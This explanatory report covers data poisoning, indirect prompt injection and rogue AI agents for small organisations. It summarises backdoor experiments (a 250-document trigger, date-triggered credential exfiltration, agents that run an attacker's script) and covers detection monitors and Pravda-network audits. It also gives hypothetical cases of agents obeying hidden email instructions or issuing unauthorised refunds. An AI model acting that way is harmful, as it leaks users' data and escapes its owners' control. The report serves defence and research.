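# Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and rogue AI agents: the threats to deployed AI in 2026 and what they mean for small organisations

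## What the three threats are and how they reach a deployed AI system

Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and rogue agents are three ways a working AI system can end up harming the people who rely on it. Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in a model's training or fine-tuning data to change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows them instead of its user's. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, sending email or making payments. A rogue agent is one that takes harmful actions outside its authorisation without an outsider having instructed it to.

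Deployed AI systems of the kind covered here run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Small organisations seldom build these models. ("Small organisation" here means a business, charity or volunteer project with fewer than 50 people; figures for other size bands are labelled.) They usually buy access in one of four forms: a chat subscription, into which staff type questions and paste text; an office assistant that can search the organisation's mail and files; a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer; or a support bot that answers customers from the organisation's own documents. Daniel Iwugo, a security specialist interviewed by BCS, the British professional body for IT, links exposure to indirect prompt injection to how much a system can access and do on its own, so plain chat is among the least exposed.

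### One assistant, three places for a fault to enter

A hypothetical firm of 12 people sells coffee machines online and pays a software vendor for a support assistant that handles its shared mailbox. The vendor rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer and adds written instructions, a search function over the firm's manuals and returns policy, and connections to the mailbox and the order system.

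Suppose a customer emails a vendor to say that a machine leaks. The vendor's software looks up the manual's page on seals and the customer's order. Fetching material while answering is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model itself. The software then joins the vendor's instructions, the email, the manual page and the order record into one long text called the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. The model may output a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to refund £180. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is done. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly describes agents as software that prompts a model, processes the output and feeds the results into the next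 prompt. A bot that can only answer questions is not an agent, but it becomes one if it can also issue refunds.

A fault in a deployed AI system shows up in a reply or an action, but it can enter when the model is trained, when it reads something or when it acts. In data poisoning, somebody may have tampered with the model's training data a year before the firm signed its contract. In indirect prompt injection, a customer's email may carry an instruction that no human reader would notice. A rogue agent may send out refunds that nobody authorised, even though nobody has interfered with it. The firm controls very little of what happens during training.

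### Training: data poisoning

A developer typically trains a language model in stages. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the open internet, in a stage called pre-training. It is then fine-tuned on sample answers and trained further on human ratings of its output. Each stage takes in material from strangers. NIST notes that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's text.

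The attacker is someone who can insert or alter some of the training data. They need no access to the coffee-machine firm and may never have heard of it. In a related attack, model poisoning, the attacker offers a ready-made model that already contains the fault. This affects organisations that download free models and run them on their own machines.

Poisoned data can bias a model's answers generally or corrupt its answers on one subject. It can also install a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In the firm's case, the trigger might be the name of one machine, and the assistant might respond by recommending spare parts from a fraudulent shop. The firm could test the assistant for a month on questions about every other product and see nothing odd. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that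 publishes ranked lists of software risks, says in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, which makes it hard to test for.

NIST calls data poisoning difficult to mount in the real world against older systems that classify things, because the attacker needs control over the training process. For generative models, it says such attacks may be practical because they can require control of only a relatively small portion of the dataset. These statements give quite different impressions of the danger, but they are compatible, because a developer who scrapes the web for training data gives a little control to everyone who publishes on it.

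The real cases that NIST lists are old, and all involve systems that kept learning from fresh input after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after interactions with users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted doctored samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the real ransomware. The support assistant would resemble these systems only if the vendor fine-tunes it on incoming customer mail, and the firm can ask the vendor whether it does.

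### Reading: indirect prompt injection

Now suppose the training data was clean, and the email about the leaking machine contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to attach other customers' order records to the reply. An employee who opened the email would see only a complaint about a leak, but the model receives the hidden instruction too.

The adversary here is anyone who can put content where the system will read it, a capability that NIST calls resource control. For an assistant attached to a public mailbox, that means anyone with an email account. As Iwugo points out, the attacker steals no credentials and breaches no perimeter. The victim is often the system's own user. That separates the indirect form from direct prompt injection, in which the person typing into the system is also the person attacking it. (The line can be thin. If the firm put the same assistant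 in a chat window on its website, the customer would be the user, and the same words typed there would count as direct injection.)

Injection works because a language model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this with the example of recruitment software. The software instructs a model to score a CV and then supplies the CV as data. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

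Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a fault familiar to web developers. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a form's name field, and the database runs it as a command. NIST describes the flaw behind prompt injection as similar. David C agrees but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent because inside the model, as he puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

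The vendor's software joins everything, including the vendor's instructions and the email, into a single text. Another program cuts that text into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and converts each one into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for all of them. The model uses these numbers to compute which token is likely to come next. No separate channel carries the vendor's instructions. The vendor can wrap the email in markers that label it as untrusted, but the markers are tokens too. Developers also train models to give more weight to text in certain positions or under certain labels, which makes attacks harder, but this is a learned tendency that nothing outside the model enforces. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not as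 a hard security boundary.

Whether such a boundary can ever be built is disputed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one representational space and nothing enforces a separation. It compares this to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and rely on external enforcement to tell them apart. Even if the proof holds, it applies only to architectures without enforced separation, and successful attacks could still become rare. Researchers are looking for ways to enforce separation. The survey of vulnerabilities lists blocks of data that the system cannot execute and external policy programs that determine which content may authorise an action.

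*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is more guarded about separating instructions from data. It poses this separation as a research problem, "if attainable", and describes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. Separation is difficult partly because users often want an assistant to act on what it reads. If a customer emails to ask for a refund, for example, the assistant's job is to deal with that request. A useful system therefore cannot simply forbid instructions in data, but has to find them and decide which to follow.

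David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that the risk in a language model will remain. Anyone assessing an assistant should therefore assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of its tools, which for the coffee-machine firm means the mailbox, the order records and the refunds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP gives similar advice in its August 2026 list, telling designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

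### Acting: rogue agents and hijacked agents

If the assistant follows the hidden line in the email and sends out the order records, indirect prompt injection has turned it into a hijacked agent, meaning one that takes harmful actions because an outsider's injected instructions steer it.

A rogue agent can do the same damage with the same tools, without an attacker. Suppose the firm's owner asks the assistant to clear a backlog of old complaints. Because the order system counts a refunded complaint as closed, the assistant issues forty refunds, using access the firm itself granted.

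The definition does not require intent, although the word "rogue" suggests it. An agent that misreads a request and takes unauthorised and harmful action qualifies, and so would one that deliberately conceals what it is doing. OWASP (2025), announcing a separate list of risks for agents, puts more emphasis on deliberate behaviour. It describes its rogue agents category as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gives an episode at the coding platform Replit as its example.

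Security companies disagree on what counts as a rogue agent. Indusface reserves "rogue" for misbehaviour that develops without any attacker, and distinguishes it from goal hijacking, in which an attacker actively redirects the agent. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* also includes agents whose drift began with an outside compromise such as a prompt injection, and classes them as rogue because of how they behave afterwards. The narrower definition is more useful to a firm that has to respond. A hijacked firm must find the offending content and keep it away from the system, whereas misbehaviour without an attacker involves no such content, so the firm needs to check the agent's task and permissions instead. Counts of "rogue agent" incidents that use PointGuard AI's definition will also include some hijackings.

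One way to tell indirect prompt injection from a rogue agent is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing without the outsider's content in its context. Answering that requires a record of the context, which a small firm has only if its vendor keeps one. If an agent wipes files because a trigger activated a backdoor, an attacker is responsible, but the case counts as data poisoning because the decisive tampering happened during training.

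An "attack vector" is the route by which an attacker reaches a target, such as training data or an incoming email. A rogue agent may involve no attacker, in which case there is no attack vector and no suspicious content for a filter to block. But the same conditions make rogue and hijacked agents dangerous. OWASP calls these conditions excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine's report breaks down into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. If an assistant can refund no more than £20 without a human's approval, that limit holds whether or not an attacker prompted the refund.

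### False documents, poisoned memory and the question of repair

Some cases don't fit the three definitions well. Suppose someone alters a page in the firm's document store so that it gives the wrong bank account for supplier payments. This is not data poisoning in the sense used here, because the model's training is untouched, and strictly it is not an injection either, because the page contains a false fact but no instruction. NIST and OWASP classify such cases differently. NIST puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, and mentions research in which a single crafted document was enough to serve a range of attackers' aims. OWASP's definition of data poisoning includes "embedding data", which is text converted into the numerical form that many retrieval systems search, so the same case could also count as data poisoning.

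It makes more sense to class false documents as a threat that enters when the system reads them. As in an injection, the attacker needs control of something the system will fetch, and removing the document removes the cause. But a better boundary between instructions and data would not help much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that adversarial data can still corrupt an agent's work through the values the agent passes to its tools, even when it follows no outside instruction. Here the assistant would carry out the owner's genuine request to pay a supplier but send the money to a thief.

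Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store a false or biased note that it will reuse in later conversations. The note also enters through what the assistant reads, sometimes through just a button on a website. OWASP gives memory poisoning its own category because the note persists after the conversation ends. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they play out within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions, or over a longer period. Poisoned memory falls in the cross-session class. The last class includes payloads in training data or in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), as well as misbehaviour with no distinct payload. Backdoors and rogue agents both belong there because neither needs to leave a malicious message in the conversation for a monitor to catch. Among the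 benchmarks in the survey, Chu found none that tests threats in the two slower classes. A single author did the sorting, so the counts in each class are approximate.

Duration matters to a small organisation mainly because it determines who has to do the repair.

| Case | How long the cause persists | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | The model's developer; the firm can switch models, or discard its own fine-tuning data if the fault lies there |
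| Indirect prompt injection | While the content is in the context, and again whenever the system rereads it | Whoever controls the content; the firm can delete an email or cut off a source |
| False document | Until someone corrects or deletes it | The firm for its own files, the publisher for an outside page |
| Poisoned memory | Across conversations, until someone deletes the note | The user or an administrator, if the product shows stored notes |
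| Rogue agent | While the same model has the same permissions and similar tasks | The firm or vendor can withdraw permissions; only the developer can change the model |

The developer's repair is the hardest of these. NIST warns that finding poisoned items in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning by other users and additional safety training. The developer's customers are in an even worse position, because nobody can read a model's weights to find faults the way a programmer can read open-source code. The firm can do far more for itself at the reading and acting points, but removing the cause there does not undo what the assistant has already done. Whoever received the order records still has them, and the firm has to ask forty customers for its money back.

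## The experiment that planted a backdoor with 250 documents

NIST says an attacker may need to control only a small portion of a generative model's training data, but doesn't specify how small. Researchers used to express the amount as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, describes backdoors planted by an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. The models had up to 7 billion parameters (the individual weights), and each learned from 100 billion tokens of text. If attackers always need a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and 0.1% of a very large dataset is more than anyone could plausibly write and plant.

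Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the backdoors they tried. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They added 250 poisoned documents to the training data of models in four sizes. Every model learned the backdoor, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

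### How the team trained the backdoor in

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes good use of a given amount of computing. That meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. To test whether the amount of clean text mattered by itself, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

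Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by several hundred tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. To a reader, these tokens would look like multilingual nonsense.

The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make whichever token actually comes next more likely. In normal prose, the preceding words help predict the next one, but after the trigger they don't. The model does best there by spreading its guesses over the whole vocabulary, so it produces gibberish when it continues the text itself. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct this behaviour. This may partly explain why extra clean text diluted the poison so little. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer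 examples.

Gibberish is a mild harm, known as denial of service, in which the model becomes useless whenever it reads the trigger, for instance on a web page it retrieves. The team chose it partly because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, only shows up reliably after fine-tuning.

The team measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a text is, token by token. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 200, the passage has a perplexity of 200. The team gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a gap of more than 50, which meant visibly degraded text, as a successful attack.

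### What happened at 100, 250 and 500 documents

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. According to the charts in Anthropic's account of the work, the gap at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the gap was between about 355 and 460 for all four models.

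Doubling the number of poisoned documents made the backdoor appear sooner, but not much stronger. The gap opened after 20 to 25% of training with 500 documents, and after 45 to 75% with 250. In both cases the models had by then trained on about 100 to 190 poisoned documents, which suggests that the runs with 100 may have fallen only a little short of the number needed. With 250 documents, the backdoor appeared last and was weakest in the smallest model. If dilution by clean text were what mattered, that model should have been the easiest to poison.

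A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The table sets that against the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Training dataset | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (smallest model, half the usual text) | 0.007% | about 3,600 |
| 12 billion tokens (smallest model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (largest model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

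For the 13-billion-parameter model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's work about 600 times.

A second experiment, with a different behaviour, supports the same conclusion. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its pre-training from a halfway point, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, the attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. The attack needed more examples only when the team packed many into the same training step, which a real attacker could hardly arrange.

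### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The study's fine-tuning experiments matter more to small organisations that fine-tune a model on their own documents or pay a vendor to do it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger phrase and received a helpful answer. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, one of the resulting models complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed.

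The researchers repeated the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to the public. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. In the formula the researchers fitted to the results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises in practice, though they warn that other formulas would fit too. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's weights, made a bigger difference than dataset size. The number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

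A backdoor that triggers an action seems to need more poisoned examples than one that switches the model's language. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to work normally until the system date reached 2026, and from then on to upload the user's credentials to outside storage alongside the requested task. Across 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered and their share of the training data did not. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and became common only from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the agents uploaded credentials even without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch.

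Suppose the vendor of the coffee-machine firm's assistant fine-tunes it on old support mail. One person with a few email accounts could send 90 messages in an afternoon. But the experimenters wrote both the request and the reply in every poisoned example, while a customer writes only the request. An outsider would have to coax the wanted replies out of the firm's staff. An attacker is more likely to get in through a ready-made dataset from the internet, a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned, or a contractor who prepares the examples. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors, and add that researchers have studied the practicality of such attacks less than that of poisoning the web.

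Reading the examples before training may not reveal the poisoning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples in which the reply is only a word of agreement such as "Sure". The examples contain no harmful answers, but after fine-tuning, the trigger leads the model to continue with harmful content.

### What further clean training removes

More training on clean data weakens a backdoor at a rate that depends on what the data contains. Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pre-training. When the team put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, it took around 100,000 clean examples to bring the attack success rate close to zero.

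Examples aimed at the bad behaviour itself worked much faster. The team trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. Souly and colleagues present this as a simulation of the safety training that developers give a model before release. The simulation favours the defender, because the team knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German and could choose examples to counter it. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has to rely on general safety training, which might not cover it.

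### From gibberish to a harmful agent

Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a product, and they left open whether teaching a model harmful behaviour would take more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model to steal data.

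A year later, several Anthropic researchers, including some of the original team, examined whether such a backdoor could cause harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data (sample conversations, preferences between answers, and practice on command-line tasks) to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download a script from the attacker's server and run it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on that machine.

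The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, it did so for 10.5%. The file paths are more worrying because the victim's own request supplies them, whereas an attacker would have to plant the punctuation in something the agent reads. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

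These percentages are higher than the chance that any single run goes wrong, because Hu and colleagues ran every prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets the trigger again and again. They also used far more poison than the 2025 experiment, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a comparable run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. Ten times the 250 documents used in 2025 therefore produced a small and noisy effect. All three models read the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether a fixed number of documents is enough to cause harmful actions, as it was for gibberish.

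The style of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent gave 3.2% with the file-path trigger after all the clean training. The 92.7% came from documents that described in ordinary prose what should happen when the trigger appeared, as if it were a fact about a computer system. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites an imitated response but not a learned "fact".

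### Whether larger models are easier or harder to poison

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. The success rate for file paths rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a different kind of poisoning. They planted text that made models favour one company over a rival without needing a trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

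The two results may be compatible, because a general bias affects many of a model's everyday answers, which gives ordinary fine-tuning a chance to correct it, whereas a backdoor stays dormant during fine-tuning. But neither team trained a model above 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion. Leading commercial models are far larger, so applying either trend to the systems that most organisations rent is an extrapolation.

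### Getting the documents into the training data

In all these pre-training experiments, the researchers placed the poison in the dataset themselves. An outside attacker would have to get it into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the real constraint. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that a single web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in website comment sections would reach a training dataset. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies many such datasets. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding pro-Kremlin propaganda in the same archive. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. When they replaced real comments with planted text in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of it survived text-extraction software, and 5.5% of that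 survived the filters for length, language and quality. The combined chance is about 0.13% per page, so getting 250 documents through would mean trying nearly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated commenting could reach that many.

That estimate could err in either direction. The team posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators, and it relies on the filtering rules of one openly published dataset. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the 250 documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. But an attacker who buys lapsed domains listed in a published dataset, the method NIST describes, controls whole pages and avoids most of these obstacles.

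Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting destroyed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The documents from the 2025 experiment would probably not survive rewriting. Fluent prose like that used by Hu and colleagues is more likely to survive, and is harder for filters to detect.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

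Pallakonda and colleagues ran their poisoned agents through 18 standard benchmarks, and the scores did not reveal the backdoor. An organisation that cannot inspect a model's training data therefore may not be able to detect a backdoor by running standard benchmarks on the finished model.

Microsoft (2026) has built a scanner that looks for traces of a backdoor in the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and repeat fragments of them when prompted with the formatting markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and tries each as a possible trigger. If a string is a real trigger, the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Incomplete triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. Microsoft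 tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms.

Fragments of a trigger may set off a backdoor even when phrases with a similar meaning do not. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Its method turned up related phrases such as "you are now deployed", which are useful clues for an investigator, but none of them set off the backdoor.

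Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through a vendor's service cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that writes different insecure code each time is harder to reconstruct, and Microsoft advises against relying on the scanner alone. A trigger also does not have to be a phrase. *SilentCall* uses the date, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model sets off the backdoor. A firm could download such a model, test it, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own documents.

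Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control what the model did next, but switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor behaviour.

The most accessible way to detect a backdoor in an agent is to check its actions, which requires no access to the model. Pallakonda and colleagues compared three methods that worked on their credential-stealing agents. The first compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, a check best suited to the sites that distribute models. The second makes the model's output more random to see whether the malicious action appears without its trigger, which anyone with the model's files and suitable software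 can do. The third monitors each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call and passes the most suspicious to a second language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the action.

The monitor stopped every malicious call in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, which would be three or four false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 calls. The perfect detection rate is less impressive because every malicious call was the same upload command in a different conversation. Still, the monitor caught uploads that someone reading only the agents' replies to their users would have missed, because the replies never mentioned them.

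## Websites written to feed false content to AI systems

In the backdoor experiments, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. The operators of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, may be trying to get false claims into AI systems by publishing them on the open web. The claims could reach a chatbot's answers if a developer trains it on the pages or if it retrieves them while answering. Only the first can be data poisoning, but press reports often call both "LLM grooming", a term coined by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation.

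### What the Pravda network publishes, and for whom

The network began in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as its administrator. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages and only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found more than 800,000 articles in the German edition over three years, with Telegram channels making up 80% of the sources.

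Very few people read these websites. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the Telegram channels linked to it averaged 43 followers. Viginum also found that the operators deliberately try to improve the sites' search engine rankings. Researchers infer from this that the intended audience is largely software.

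That inference is reasonable but indirect, because an operator paid by volume would leave much the same evidence. The American Sunlight Project's researchers write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads Dougan's stories, but his boast is not evidence of what TigerWeb's directors intended.

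The clearest documents about intent concern a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company that works for the Kremlin. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen* describes a leaked project plan from January 2026 for a German-language imitation of Wikipedia with over 200,000 pages, intended partly for training AI platforms such as ChatGPT. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studied an earlier leak from the agency, has little doubt that the material is genuine. Watson reports that the agency feeds about 500 hand-edited articles a month to AI platforms, while Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying Bloomberg, gives a figure of at least 100 and treats the 200,000 pages as a plan. The documents record what the agency hoped to do for its client, but they don't show whether ChatGPT absorbed any of the material.

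### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

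In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 the same 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

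Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams worded their questions and scored the answers. NewsGuard asked the chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten accepted the false premise, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. Three of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues asked also covered familiar stories that mainstream outlets had thoroughly debunked. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues didn't, and it didn't publish results for each chatbot, so nobody can compare the results for the four that both teams tested.

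NewsGuard's 33% figure also shows less about Pravda itself than the headline suggests. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false story on a Pravda site, and chatbots sometimes included such links in answers that debunked the claim. At least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a falsehood therefore had no Pravda link. This is partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. Since the network copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot could also have picked up the same falsehood from the original. Similarly, in the Harvard figures, Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers but never linked to Pravda.

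Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics on which reputable information is scarce, so a search returns whatever exists. Their main evidence is that the links appeared only in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in response to all kinds of questions.

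The evidence for this is weaker than a sample of 416 answers suggests, because all 34 links came from five pairings of a question with a chatbot. In three of those pairings, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight runs. More importantly, the data void and propaganda campaign explanations can both be true. The void explains why a false page reached the top of the results, but somebody still had to publish the page. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But Pravda publishes some 10,000 articles a day, so it will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

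### What audits found in 2026

Unlike the earlier audits, a test by the public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the links. Google objected, fairly, that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, but the search engines were given the same questions.

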